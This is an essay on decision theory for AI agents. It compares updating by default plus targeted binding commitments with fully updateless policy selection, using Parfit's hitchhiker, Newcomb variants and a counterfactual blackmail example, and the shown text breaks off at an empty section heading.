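# Updating by Default and Committing in Advance: An Alternative to Fully Updateless AI Agents

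## Updating, policies and binding

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility: for each option, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and choose the option with the largest sum. The rule does not specify which probabilities to use when an agent learns things before it acts. The usual view is that the agent should use its beliefs at the time of acting. Some decision theorists, many of them concerned with artificial intelligence, hold instead that an agent does better to fix its whole plan from its starting beliefs and carry it out whatever it later observes.

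In ordinary cases the two views lead to the same behaviour. The behaviour differs mainly when someone else predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction. People seldom meet an exact copy of themselves or a near-perfect predictor of their behaviour. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that AI systems may meet both often, because other agents can copy or inspect a system's source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces).

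### The basic terms

To update is to replace one's initial probabilities with probabilities conditional on what one has since observed. Someone who gave rain a 30% chance and then hears it on the roof should now be nearly certain of it. There is a good argument for updating this way, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits to Brian Skyrms. He showed that an agent planning to learn by any other rule will, in some specially contrived series of choices, settle on a course that is certain to turn out worse than another available to it. An updateful agent conditions on everything it has observed and then picks the action that looks best.

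A policy is a complete mapping from possible observations to actions, such as "if it rains, take the umbrella; if it is dry, leave it". An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best given its starting beliefs. It still responds to evidence, since the policy can prescribe different actions for different observations, but it never uses that evidence to rank the policies again.

The difference matters because the value of an action can depend on when one judges it. Its ex ante value is judged before the relevant facts are known, and its ex post value afterwards. Fire insurance is a good purchase ex ante but, for most householders, a waste of money ex post. The arrangement still works because the insurer collects the premium before the year begins.

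A predictor is anyone or anything that acts on a forecast of what the agent will do, even if the forecast is sometimes wrong. A lender who assesses a borrower is an everyday example, and a program that reads another program's code before trading with it also counts.

Decision theorists also disagree about how to assess a single act. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, holding fixed everything the act cannot influence, including the past. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) choose the act they would most like to learn they had chosen, so an act can gain value as a sign of something good that it does not cause.

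Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first described in print in 1969, is the standard case for distinguishing evidential from causal decision theory. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because the expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. A causal decision theorist usually ends up with only $1,000, but takes both boxes because their contents are already fixed and taking the transparent one adds $1,000 either way.

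### Parfit's hitchhiker

The agent in Newcomb's problem sees nothing relevant before choosing, so updating does not affect the choice. Updating does cause the problem in a story from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He promises the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, payable on arrival. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what would be worse for himself. Both of them can see that he will not pay once he is home, so he spends the night in the desert.

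Later writers raised the stakes and put numbers in. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, the traveller is dying, the fee is $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind costs the traveller the equivalent of $1,000,000. Count that outcome as zero and rescue as $1,000,000, and suppose that the driver's forecast is right 99% of the time whichever sort of traveller he meets. Then:

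- a traveller who would pay gets the ride 99% of the time and expects 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010;
- a traveller who would not pay gets it only when the driver errs, and expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

The gap is $979,010. The argument depends very little on the driver's skill at forecasting, because with these stakes the payer comes out ahead as long as the forecast is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

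Once the traveller is safely in the city and at the cash machine, paying leaves her with $999,000 and refusing leaves her with $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist refuses because nothing she does now can put her back in the desert. An evidential decision theorist also refuses. She already knows that the driver rescued her, so paying would give her no further evidence of that and would leave her $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly say that she will pay.

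Parfit argued that the traveller cannot simply decide, while still in the desert, to keep her promise, even though that decision would be better for her. She knows that she will prefer to break it once she arrives, and nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do.

### The earlier self and the later self

The traveller in the desert and the traveller in the city want the same things, and neither has made a mistake. They disagree about paying because they average over different sets of possibilities. In the desert, the traveller counts both the branch in which the driver takes her and the branch in which he drives off, and her readiness to pay the $1,000 shifts nearly all the probability to the first. In the city, she knows strictly more. She has updated, so the branch in which he drives off has dropped out of her calculation, and with it her reason to pay. The conflict is sharper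 in counterfactual mugging, where the agent must pay after it has already lost a coin toss.

Most decisions that stretch over time cause no such trouble for an updateful agent. Peter Hammond showed (as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that an agent with standard expected-utility preferences who updates in the standard way can plan to follow whichever path looks best at the start, and that only such an agent can always do so. In his argument, the chances along those paths do not depend on what the agent would do at a later fork. With a predictor, this condition fails, because the traveller's chance of reaching the city depends on what she would do there.

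The literature on choice over time has three standard responses to a plan that one's later self will want to drop. Ulysses is the usual example. He would most like to hear the sirens unrestrained and then sail home, but once he hears them he will want to stay.

A naive chooser assumes she can follow any plan through, and starts on the one that looks best. For example, a naive Ulysses sails unrestrained and never gets home. A naive traveller sincerely intends to pay the driver, but her intention doesn't help her if the driver is predicting what she will do in the city.

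A sophisticated chooser works backwards. She predicts what she will choose at each later point, rules out the paths she will not follow, and takes the best of the rest. Sophisticated Ulysses has the crew tie him to the mast, accepting some humiliation in order to get home. The sophisticated traveller sees that she would refuse to pay, so she looks for a way to bind herself to paying, without which she will stay in the desert. By the figures above, such a way would be worth up to $979,010 to her.

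A resolute chooser sticks to the plan that looked best at the outset. A resolute traveller pays, so a driver who knows that she is resolute gives her the ride. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the idea makes sense on the usual understanding of choice. If someone prefers, all things considered, to keep her money, it is unclear what it would mean for her to choose to hand it over. If she cares about keeping her word, that concern belongs in her preferences, so there is no conflict. Or the later moment might not really be a point of free choice, in which case resoluteness begins to look like a form of binding, like being tied to the mast. Resolute choice also requires an earlier plan. An updateless agent doesn't need one, because it can work out on the spot which policy would have looked best from its starting beliefs.

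### Binding

Commitment, or binding, is a step taken now that fixes a later action, so that the later self no longer chooses it. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast to guard against a change in what he wanted. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that the ability to bind oneself can be indispensable even to an agent who stays rational and whose values don't change. Their example involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. She may stay in the Garden if she takes finitely many, and must leave if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she gets more apple by taking this one. So if she is sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, she takes every piece and loses the Garden. Resolving to stop after a million does not help,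 because she will have the same reason to take the next piece. If she can irrevocably commit herself to the first million and no more, she cannot reconsider, and on their account she then has no future decisions to make.

Schwarz says in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that binding yourself turns your future self into an automaton. If an agent binds herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, she will take one box, but she won't be making a decision when she does.

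Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two things the ability to bind oneself could mean. It could be extra resolve, or it could be extra options, each leading straight to the outcome that some course of action would have produced. He argues that Arntzenius and his co-authors must mean the second. Resolve would not help an agent who always follows standard decision theory, since by definition she never carries out a plan that violates it. Extra options do help her. Suppose the traveller in the desert has a device that will transfer $1,000 to the driver on arrival, and the driver can see it. Switching it on is then worth $989,010, and leaving it off is worth $10,000. A causal and an evidential decision theorist both switch it on, and neither has to abandon her theory, because switching it on comes before the forecast and helps to cause the rescue.

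The commitment can also be targeted. Meacham allows for acts that bind an agent only if a particular situation comes up and leave all her other choices unchanged.

Philosophers disagree about what binding shows about rationality. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that agents who do badly because they cannot bind themselves are held back by that inability rather than by irrationality, so their losses do not count against standard decision theory. Meacham replies that a problem with a binding option is a different problem from one without it, so saying that the traveller would do well if she could bind herself does not help a traveller who cannot. He adds that some decision rules do help her, such as doing whatever she would have bound herself to do. His reply has force when an agent really lacks the option, but much less when the agent can acquire it in time. How often artificial agents can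 do so is partly an engineering question.

### How to evaluate, and whether to update first

Discussions of these cases often conflate the question of whether to evaluate an option by its effects or by its news value with the question of whether to update before evaluating it. MacDermott and colleagues treat the two as separate. In their scheme, an updateful agent conditions on what it has seen and evaluates acts, while an updateless agent evaluates whole policies without conditioning. Either can evaluate causally or evidentially, which gives four kinds of agent.

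Two more cases illustrate the differences. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see what is in both boxes. The predictor has put $1 million in one of them only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing the million there, would take only that box. Yudkowsky and Soares show that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, with leaving the $1,000 behind corresponding to paying the fee. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents with identical code choose separately whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

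| Agent | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateful CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |

In the transparent version, only updating matters. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that either updateful agent can expect about $11,000, and that either would accept a binding commitment to take only the full box, which raises its expected winnings to $990,010. With the twin, only the method of evaluation matters, so giving up updating does not make a causal decision theorist cooperate. Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, changes both. Its followers act as they would have wished to commit to act, and they treat their choice as determining what every copy or accurate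 model of their reasoning does.

Updateless CDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem depends on the assumption that the agent's policy is among the causes of the prediction. If the prediction was made before the agent could adopt any policy, a causal decision theorist sees nothing to gain from one-boxing. The same limit applies to Son-of-CDT, the procedure she would rewrite herself to follow from a given moment on.

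Three designs for an AI agent handle the hitchhiker's problem differently. The hybrid agent updates on everything it observes and makes targeted commitments only for the kinds of situation where it expects to be predicted or to have to bargain. The updateless agent uses policy selection, choosing the policy that is best according to its starting beliefs and then doing what that policy prescribes for whatever it observes. The agent with a general commitment promises once that in every future case it will do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, so it does not need to foresee each case.

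## The case for updating by default and committing when it pays

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue for policy selection but allow that updating on one's observations is usually the best policy. Defenders of the hybrid design start from that concession. If updating serves an agent well in nearly every situation, the agent needs a remedy only for the few kinds of situation where its later reasoning will predictably leave it worse off, and it can look for those in advance.

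DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, defends a position of this kind. He argues that a causal decision theorist can commit to resisting exploitation, or to one-boxing in the Newcomb-like situations she expects, and still judge everything by CDT. She need not then behave as though she had committed in situations where she never had the chance. As a procedure for an AI agent, this comes to five steps:

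1. Notice a kind of situation in which the later self will choose something that the present self would pay to prevent.
2. Ask whether another party's behaviour depends causally on what the agent has bound itself to do. If it doesn't, leave the matter to updating.
3. Compare the expected result of binding, including what binding costs, with the expected result of staying free.
4. If binding comes out ahead, bind, and state which situations the commitment covers and what ends it.
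5. Everywhere else, update on the evidence and choose the best act.

The causal question rules out commitments that nobody will respond to. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) offers a way to formalize it. The paper represents a game as a graph of causes and effects with a node for each player's policy, and models a commitment as an intervention that sets one player's node to a fixed value before the game begins. The other side may have reason to act differently if the player reveals the intervention, but if she keeps it private, they cannot respond to it and she has only given up options.

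Timing matters as well as visibility. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent about to face a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent follows CDT and can rewrite itself before the copying, it will make itself a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, a rewrite would change only one of the two, so the agent sees no reason to make it. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) draws a similar line in Newcomb's problem. He requires that participants have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking might influence the prediction.

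### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI agent that has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher with a reputation for honesty gets hold of its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. The virus stays dormant for a day after its release, and during that day the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if quite sure the agent will pay.

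Once the virus is out, an updateful agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can see this in the agent's code and therefore releases the virus. An agent certain to refuse would never have received the demand. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT recommends paying after the release but also recommends building agents that refuse. If an agent's code were about to leak, CDT would have it pay for the chance to commit to refusing before the leak.

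A hybrid agent can use that opportunity. The researcher's decision depends on the agent's code, so a commitment that the agent writes into its code before the theft will change the forecast. In a variant called retro blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code, so a new commitment can't causally affect the forecast. Even when a commitment would change the forecast, the agent still has to check that the benefits of binding itself outweigh the drawbacks.

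Take a fixed period, say a year. Let *b* be the chance that someone blackmails the agent if it stays free, *e* the chance that someone attacks even though the agent has bound itself to refuse, and *c* the cost of binding in millions of dollars. A free agent pays up when the demand comes, and expects to lose 100*b*. A bound agent refuses and takes the damage, so it expects to lose 150*e* + *c*. Binding pays when

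150*e* + *c* < 100*b*.

With *b* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.01, the free agent expects to lose $10 million and the bound agent $1.5 million plus the cost of binding, so the commitment is worthwhile if binding costs less than $8.5 million. These probabilities are only illustrative. If both were a hundred times smaller, binding would have to cost less than $85,000.

Even a costless commitment can be a mistake. If *c* is zero, *e* must still be less than two-thirds of *b*, so the commitment must deter more than a third of the attacks. Two-thirds is the ratio of the demand to the damage, so the condition is much harder to meet when the demand is small. If the blackmailer asked for $1 million and threatened the same $150 million of damage, the commitment would have to deter more than 149 of every 150 attacks. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), describes an extreme case in which the victim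 can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. He thinks refusing would be insane. One of his readers replied that functional decision theory would also recommend paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer sometimes strikes regardless of the forecast.

An agent might therefore bind itself to refuse only the larger demands. With the figures above, and if binding costs nothing, refusing is better than paying when the demand exceeds $15 million. But a blackmailer who can read that limit will ask for slightly less. If the chance of a demand stays at one in ten, the agent expects to lose nearly $1.5 million a year, about what it would lose by refusing every demand.

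Binding costs more than the price of setting it up. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers commitment by escrow and describes its transaction costs, lost interest and option value as small. In the blackmail problem, the agent would have to put more than $50 million in escrow, which it would forfeit if it ever paid a blackmailer, to make refusing cheaper than paying during an attack. At 4% interest, $50 million earns $2 million a year, well below the $8.5 million that the commitment is worth.

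Functional decision theorists count any such cost against CDT. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) objects that a causal decision theorist has to pay a penalty just to have fewer options, whereas an agent that follows functional decision theory needs neither the payment nor an opportunity to commit. This advantage is real where forecasts are good, but the same paper notes that this free form of commitment works better the more predictive power the opponent has. A blackmailer who cannot read the agent's reasoning has no reason to hold back, but might well be able to check an escrow account.

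### Scope and exit

A loosely worded commitment will cover situations where nobody is responding to it. Suppose the virus escapes from a laboratory by accident, and a company sells the cure for $100 million. Refusing to buy it deters no one and wastes $50 million. The agent should bind itself to refuse only threats made to extract payment.

Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge is a stranger example of the danger in binding without knowing what one will face. A demon offers the usual two boxes, but she has put the million in the opaque box only if she worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Any sensible agent takes both boxes here. An agent who had bound herself to one-boxing in the original problem leaves with $1,000, while an agent disposed to two-box there leaves with $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks that nobody can say which disposition does better without more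 information about the world. A commenter objected that people who reward good character are everywhere and vengeful demons are rare. That is surely right, but it is the kind of information about the world that a hybrid agent gathers, by updating, before it binds.

Exit conditions are harder to write than they look. If the agent can drop its commitment whenever its losses seem bad enough, the researcher will foresee this and attack. Requiring a month's notice to withdraw is safer, because the virus leaves only a day in which to pay, but a blackmailer who can build a virus that stays dormant for two months will avoid this safeguard. If the commitment has an expiry date, a patient blackmailer can wait for it to pass, so the agent must renew the commitment in good time for as long as the threat lasts.

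### Why the agent has to bind itself

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller in the desert would gladly rig a bomb to blow off her arm in the city if she failed to pay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised the awkward question of why she would go to such trouble when she could simply pay.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni answers with time-slice rationality, a view he takes from the philosopher Brian Hedden. It treats the earlier and later selves as separate decision-makers, each of which ought to do what is best on its own evidence. DiGiovanni compares the self in the city to the traveller's mother, who cares about the traveller's survival as much as the traveller does. She meets the pair on arrival, and the driver, who is too frail to do any harm, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to, because her child is already safe. If the earlier self can bind the later one,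 it ought to, and it needs no updateless theory to justify this. If it cannot, DiGiovanni, like Arntzenius and colleagues, blames that inability rather than the later self.

An intention to pay does not count as binding. People carry out most of their intentions, but DiGiovanni says this is because usually either nothing relevant changes before they act or something makes following through attractive in its own right. For example, someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym finds, once there, that exercising is easier than going home. Someone who sees a million dollars in one transparent box and a thousand in the other has no similar help in leaving the thousand behind. DiGiovanni worries that people who overrate their resolve pass up the better act without getting the benefit of a commitment, since they could have chosen otherwise all along.

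Critics see a defect in any agent that has to restrain itself. This objection came up in a 2026 exchange about a different puzzle, in which agents without precise probabilities can make choices on a pair of bets that guarantee a loss. *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* proposed that such agents make binding commitments rather than plans, because a binding commitment leaves no later choice for anyone to call irrational. Another participant posted a rebuttal, written by the AI model Claude, that an agent who has to bind herself against choices her own beliefs permit has defective beliefs. Whatever its merit in that puzzle, the objection applies poorly to blackmail. The stock-trading agent's beliefs are accurate before and after the release, and its problem is that someone profits by forecasting what it will do.

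One can accept the case for binding without giving up two-boxing, as Schwarz does. He holds that an agent cannot rationally decide to take one box, whether or not the boxes are transparent. Yet he calls it uncontroversial that an agent who knows about the problem before the prediction, and can commit to one-boxing, should do so. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he likewise distinguishes the right choice for someone facing a blackmailer from the right choice for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. The engineer may have good reason to build an agent that refuses to pay.

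His own suggestion for the engineer is to change what the agent cares about. If the agent has enough pride to prefer ruin to submission, CDT will recommend refusing. In the blackmail problem, the pride would have to outweigh $50 million. Pride can have the same effect as a commitment, but its scope is broader because it still applies when the demand is trivial. A commenter on the same post raised a deeper objection: adjusting an agent's goals to get the right behaviour blurs the distinction between goals and strategies, and leaves no standard for judging the strategies. A targeted commitment avoids that problem because it leaves the agent's goals unchanged.

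### What competition rewards

Supporters of functional and updateless theories often argue that competition should favour their agents over agents that follow CDT, because their agents collect more money in Newcomb-like problems. DiGiovanni thinks this argument confuses two traits. The first is being an agent that others treat better once they have observed it. The second is doing what would have helped if the agent could have influenced others' beliefs, when it actually had no chance to do so. Competition rewards the first trait, and a causal decision theorist can have it by committing where others will notice. DiGiovanni makes the same reply to the claim that updateless agents will outcompete updateful followers of EDT.

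DiGiovanni's best example comes from bargaining. Suppose an agent must settle its demand before the other side can observe it, and its beliefs favour asking for a large share. A modest demand that nobody sees in time doesn't soften the other side's position, so competition gives the agent little reason to hold back, even though a visible commitment to modesty might have helped. When both sides rush to commit, they are in a commitment race. His other example, paying in a counterfactual mugging that the agent had no chance to prepare for, is less convincing. One commenter put the stakes at an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100. If the mugger can predict who would pay, agents disposed to pay gain $4,950 on average, however they acquired that disposition. The hybrid agent matches them only if it anticipated the problem.

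The same commenter argued that a causal agent that makes all these commitments has effectively become updateless. DiGiovanni answers with a comparison to consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. A consequentialist may do more good by following fixed rules, such as keeping promises, than by calculating each time, even though the rules will sometimes lead to a worse result. She is still a consequentialist, because she chose the rules for their consequences. By the same reasoning, an agent that binds itself because binding has good effects is still a causal decision theorist.

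Training may even steer agents away from one-boxing. DiGiovanni cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues on value-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to estimate how much reward each action brings. Under some assumptions, such a system can settle only on ratifiable policies, which still look best when the agent assumes it will follow them. In Newcomb's problem, the ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

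### How often the problem arises

The hybrid design works only if the situations that call for binding are few or predictable enough for the agent to foresee. Nate Soares has argued that Newcomb-like problems are everywhere, because people constantly leak information about how they make decisions and others act on it. For instance, untrustworthiness shows in people's faces, so others probably already suspect someone who is about to cheat.

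DiGiovanni disputes this with the tickle defence. Cheating and a shifty expression are correlated across the population because dishonest motives produce both. But someone deciding whether to cheat already knows roughly how tempted she is and how she has been reasoning. Given that knowledge, her final choice gives her no further evidence about what her face showed a minute ago. EDT and CDT therefore recommend the same choice. She can still influence her expression causally, as people often do. A job candidate who resolves beforehand to be bold walks in confidently, and the interviewer responds to that. If he walks in shy, acting boldly at the last minute cannot undo the first impression.

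The argument requires good but not perfect self-knowledge. DiGiovanni claims only that people can usually see enough of their own motives to remove whatever part of the correlation would have affected the decision. A commenter thought he was making it sound too easy, since trying to cultivate a habit is not the same as being the kind of person who has it. The objection is fair, because people cannot rewrite themselves at will, but it concerns how well they can bind themselves and doesn't make the interview a Newcomb problem.

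Neal's conditions for a true Newcomb problem show how demanding the standard is. Nothing the participant knows, including her first inclination and the progress of her deliberations, may alter her estimate of how reliable the forecast is, given the choice she makes. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has examined the real-life cases that others have proposed and concluded that none of them qualifies. Neal thinks that an experimenter could build one with present technology, using statistical patterns in people's choices, but he doubts that anyone ever will. (He would take both boxes.)

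His first condition, however, is that the participants are human, and software is easier to forecast. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers forecast by running the agent's code, the forecast reproduces the reasoning that leads to the choice, so much of the correlation between forecast and choice may well remain even when the agent knows its own motives. The everyday examples are therefore good evidence that people seldom need more than ordinary updating, but much weaker evidence about AI agents. For AI agents, the case for the hybrid depends on their ability to recognise in advance who can read their code and what those readers might do with it.

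### Later evidence and early beliefs

An agent that updates by default can use everything it learns and doesn't depend on whatever it happened to believe at the start. Soto explains in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an agent whose actions depend on later information can respond well to what it finds, but others may exploit this. No rule for when to let actions depend on later information suits every agent regardless of its beliefs. An updateless agent decides this from its starting beliefs, so two such agents with different starting beliefs may choose incompatible policies. Soto suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complex environments, partly because a mistaken starting belief can lock them into a policy that no later evidence will change.

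Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Soto's argument, saying that updateless agents never need to avoid information. Soto agreed, but said his argument is about how much an agent's actions should depend on information, and that the agent still has to decide this using some set of beliefs.

That point applies to the hybrid agent as well. It judges *b* and *e* by its beliefs on the day it binds itself, and it may judge badly. But those beliefs can be much better informed than its starting ones, and they govern only the situations the commitment covers. Suppose the agent spends $2 million a year on an escrow account and then learns that the chance of blackmail was never more than one in a thousand. It has wasted the money, but it can let the commitment lapse. The larger risk is an attack that comes while the commitment is in force, when refusing costs $50 million more than paying would have. The agent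 has to accept that risk when it binds itself, because a commitment it could escape during an attack would not deter anyone.

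## The case for choosing one whole policy in advance

The hybrid agent has to notice a dangerous kind of situation, find a way to bind itself, and spend the resources this takes, all before anyone predicts what it will do. An agent that chooses its whole policy at the start doesn't have to do any of this. If someone blackmails it, it works out that the best policy includes refusing, and refuses. Defenders of full updatelessness think any agent can have this advantage without doing worse in the cases where ordinary updating works well.

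### Dai's rule

The cryptographer Wei Dai gave the idea its modern form in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which treats the agent as a computer program. The program receives an input, which contains all its memories and everything it has sensed, and must return an output. Its choice has effects wherever the program runs, so if a predictor runs a copy of it, or different code that always gives the same answers, the choice also determines what the predictor will find. Dai's agent therefore considers all the ways the world might be, weights them by its starting probabilities, and returns the output with the best expected result across all of them.

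In counterfactual mugging, for example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the coin lands heads, an updateful agent keeps its money because it knows that the tails branch did not happen. An agent following Dai's rule still counts that branch, so it pays, because a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average. The predictor need not be perfect, since paying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

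Dai's rule has no separate step for updating, but it produces the same behaviour as updating where updating works best. In his example, an agent draws balls one at a time from an urn holding five red and five white. Before each draw, it states the probability that the next ball will be red and receives a logarithmic score for accuracy. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those left, as an updating agent would. That share is one half at first and four-ninths if the first ball was red. This policy scores −7.98 in total whatever the order of the balls, while an agent that always says one half scores −10.

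Dai's first version of updateless decision theory chose the best output only for the input received, and he later found that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and lets it ask for $10 or $20. He also simulates what it would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that sees heads and chooses only its answer to heads must guess its answer to tails. If it thinks the chance that it would ask for $20 on tails is less than one in three, it asks for $10. An agent that compares whole policies asks for $20 on both heads and tails, because that policy earns $20, while asking for $10 on both earns $10 and the two mixed policies earn nothing.

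McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the corrected rule in symbols. Let *f* be a policy, *E* a complete history of the world and *U*(*E*) its utility. Let *M*(*f*, *E*) be the probability, by the agent's starting beliefs, that *E* happens if the agent follows *f*. Summing over all histories gives the value of the policy:

*EU*(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*).

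The agent finds the policy *f*\* with the highest value and, on observing *x*, does *f*\*(*x*). The ranking doesn't depend on the observation, so the agent needs to do the calculation only once.

Choosing a whole policy even once is hard. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations before choosing between two actions faces 1,024 possible sequences of observations, so it has 2 to the power 1,024 policies to compare. For simplicity, Dai described a brute-force search, but he expected a real agent to do something cleverer. A deeper difficulty is filling in *M*, because the agent must know how other programs would behave if its own program gave a different answer, which is partly a mathematical question rather than a causal one. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities but did not specify how it works. Soares and Fallenstein, writing later, knew of no fully satisfactory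 way to formalize it.

### The imitation argument

Soares and Fallenstein's main argument for the rule is that a policy selector can always act like an updateful agent, but the reverse isn't always possible.

The first half follows from the definitions. An updateful agent does something in response to each observation, so its behaviour is itself a policy, *g*. The selector has *g* among its candidates, so it adopts either *g* or a policy that it expects to do better. The selector therefore cannot do worse than the updateful agent, judged by the starting beliefs.

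Usually *g* is the best policy. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of observing *x*, and *V*(*x*, *a*) the expected utility of doing *a* after observing *x*. If the agent's policy has no influence on what it will observe, and the result after each observation depends only on what the agent does there, then

*EU*(*f*) = Σ *P*(*x*) × *V*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

Each observation has its own term, so the agent gets the largest total by choosing the best action for each observation separately, as an updating agent does.

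The first assumption fails when there is a predictor, because *P*(*x*) then depends on *f*. In the blackmail problem, the probability of seeing the virus is 1 for an agent whose policy is to pay and 0 for one whose policy is to refuse. Refusing is worse than paying once the virus has appeared, but that outcome has probability 0 under a policy of refusing, so it doesn't lower the policy's expected value. An updateful agent conditions on having seen the virus, so it ignores this probability and pays.

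Soares and Fallenstein also describe a trick that works on evidential decision theorists. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. She sends it a letter, explaining the scheme and asking for $100 million, only if there is a scandal or the agent will pay, but not both. An updateful evidential agent that receives the letter reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, so it pays. Before any letter arrives, an agent whose policy is to refuse expects to lose $0.6 million from the possible scandal. An agent whose policy is to pay expects to lose that plus $99.6 million in payments, because it gets the letter whenever there is no scandal. Its payments never prevent a scandal. A causal decision theorist refuses without policy selection, but an evidential one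 needs to stop updating or bind itself.

The imitation argument works only if other people respond to what the agent does and not to how it decides. If somebody gave money to agents simply for being updateful, a selector could copy all their choices and still not get the money. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such cases exist and call them unfair. Their example is a predictor who rewards only agents that always pick the alphabetically first option. They consider Newcomb's predictor fair because she responds only to which boxes the agent will take and pays anyone who predictably takes one.

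### Why the agent cannot update first

Choosing the best policy instead of the best act does not help if the agent has already updated, as MacDermott and colleagues explain. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees a million dollars in the second box. If it conditions on this and then compares policies, the million is there in every possibility it still considers. The policy of leaving the thousand scores $1,000,000 and the policy of taking both boxes scores $1,001,000, so it takes both.

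Before the agent looks, leaving the thousand is much the better policy because it raises the chance that the million is there. Once the agent has seen the million and set that chance to 1, it can no longer count this effect. To act as it would have committed to act, the agent must both evaluate policies and avoid conditioning on what it has seen. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection". They add that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy after conditioning gives a different answer from choosing an act after conditioning.

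They also point out that the agent doesn't need to have had an earlier chance to bind itself. Suppose it walks into the room without having thought about the problem, realises that it would have liked to commit to leaving the thousand, and leaves it. There is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this, in which case the agent gets the million. A hybrid agent that had not committed in advance would take both boxes and almost always find the second one empty.

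### Information

Critics sometimes describe updateless agents as afraid to learn things, which Yudkowsky denies because he sees learning as responding to new information the way one's past self would have wanted in that branch of possibility. An updateless agent learns everything it can, and its earlier standpoint determines only how it responds. Its counterparts in other branches can therefore rely on it whatever it finds out.

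Updateful agents, unlike policy selectors, have a reason to avoid information. Suppose the coin in the mugging has landed but is still covered, and the agent is an evidential decision theorist. If it must answer before seeing the coin, it agrees to pay on heads, because agreeing is good evidence that the predictor will reward it on tails. If it sees heads first, it refuses. So it should be willing to give up nearly $4,950 to keep the coin covered until it has answered. A policy selector can look immediately, because it will pay on heads either way.

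An agent that chooses a whole policy in advance can always choose one that ignores a new observation. Extra information therefore adds to its options without removing any, and cannot lower the value of the best one. The exception is when someone else reacts to the fact that the agent knows something. Yudkowsky allows for a perverse party who punishes agents for having learned, but thinks that party would also have to lose something by doing so. This rebuts the charge that these agents avoid information, but not Soto's narrower point about their reliance on their starting beliefs.

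### Whether carrying out the policy is rational

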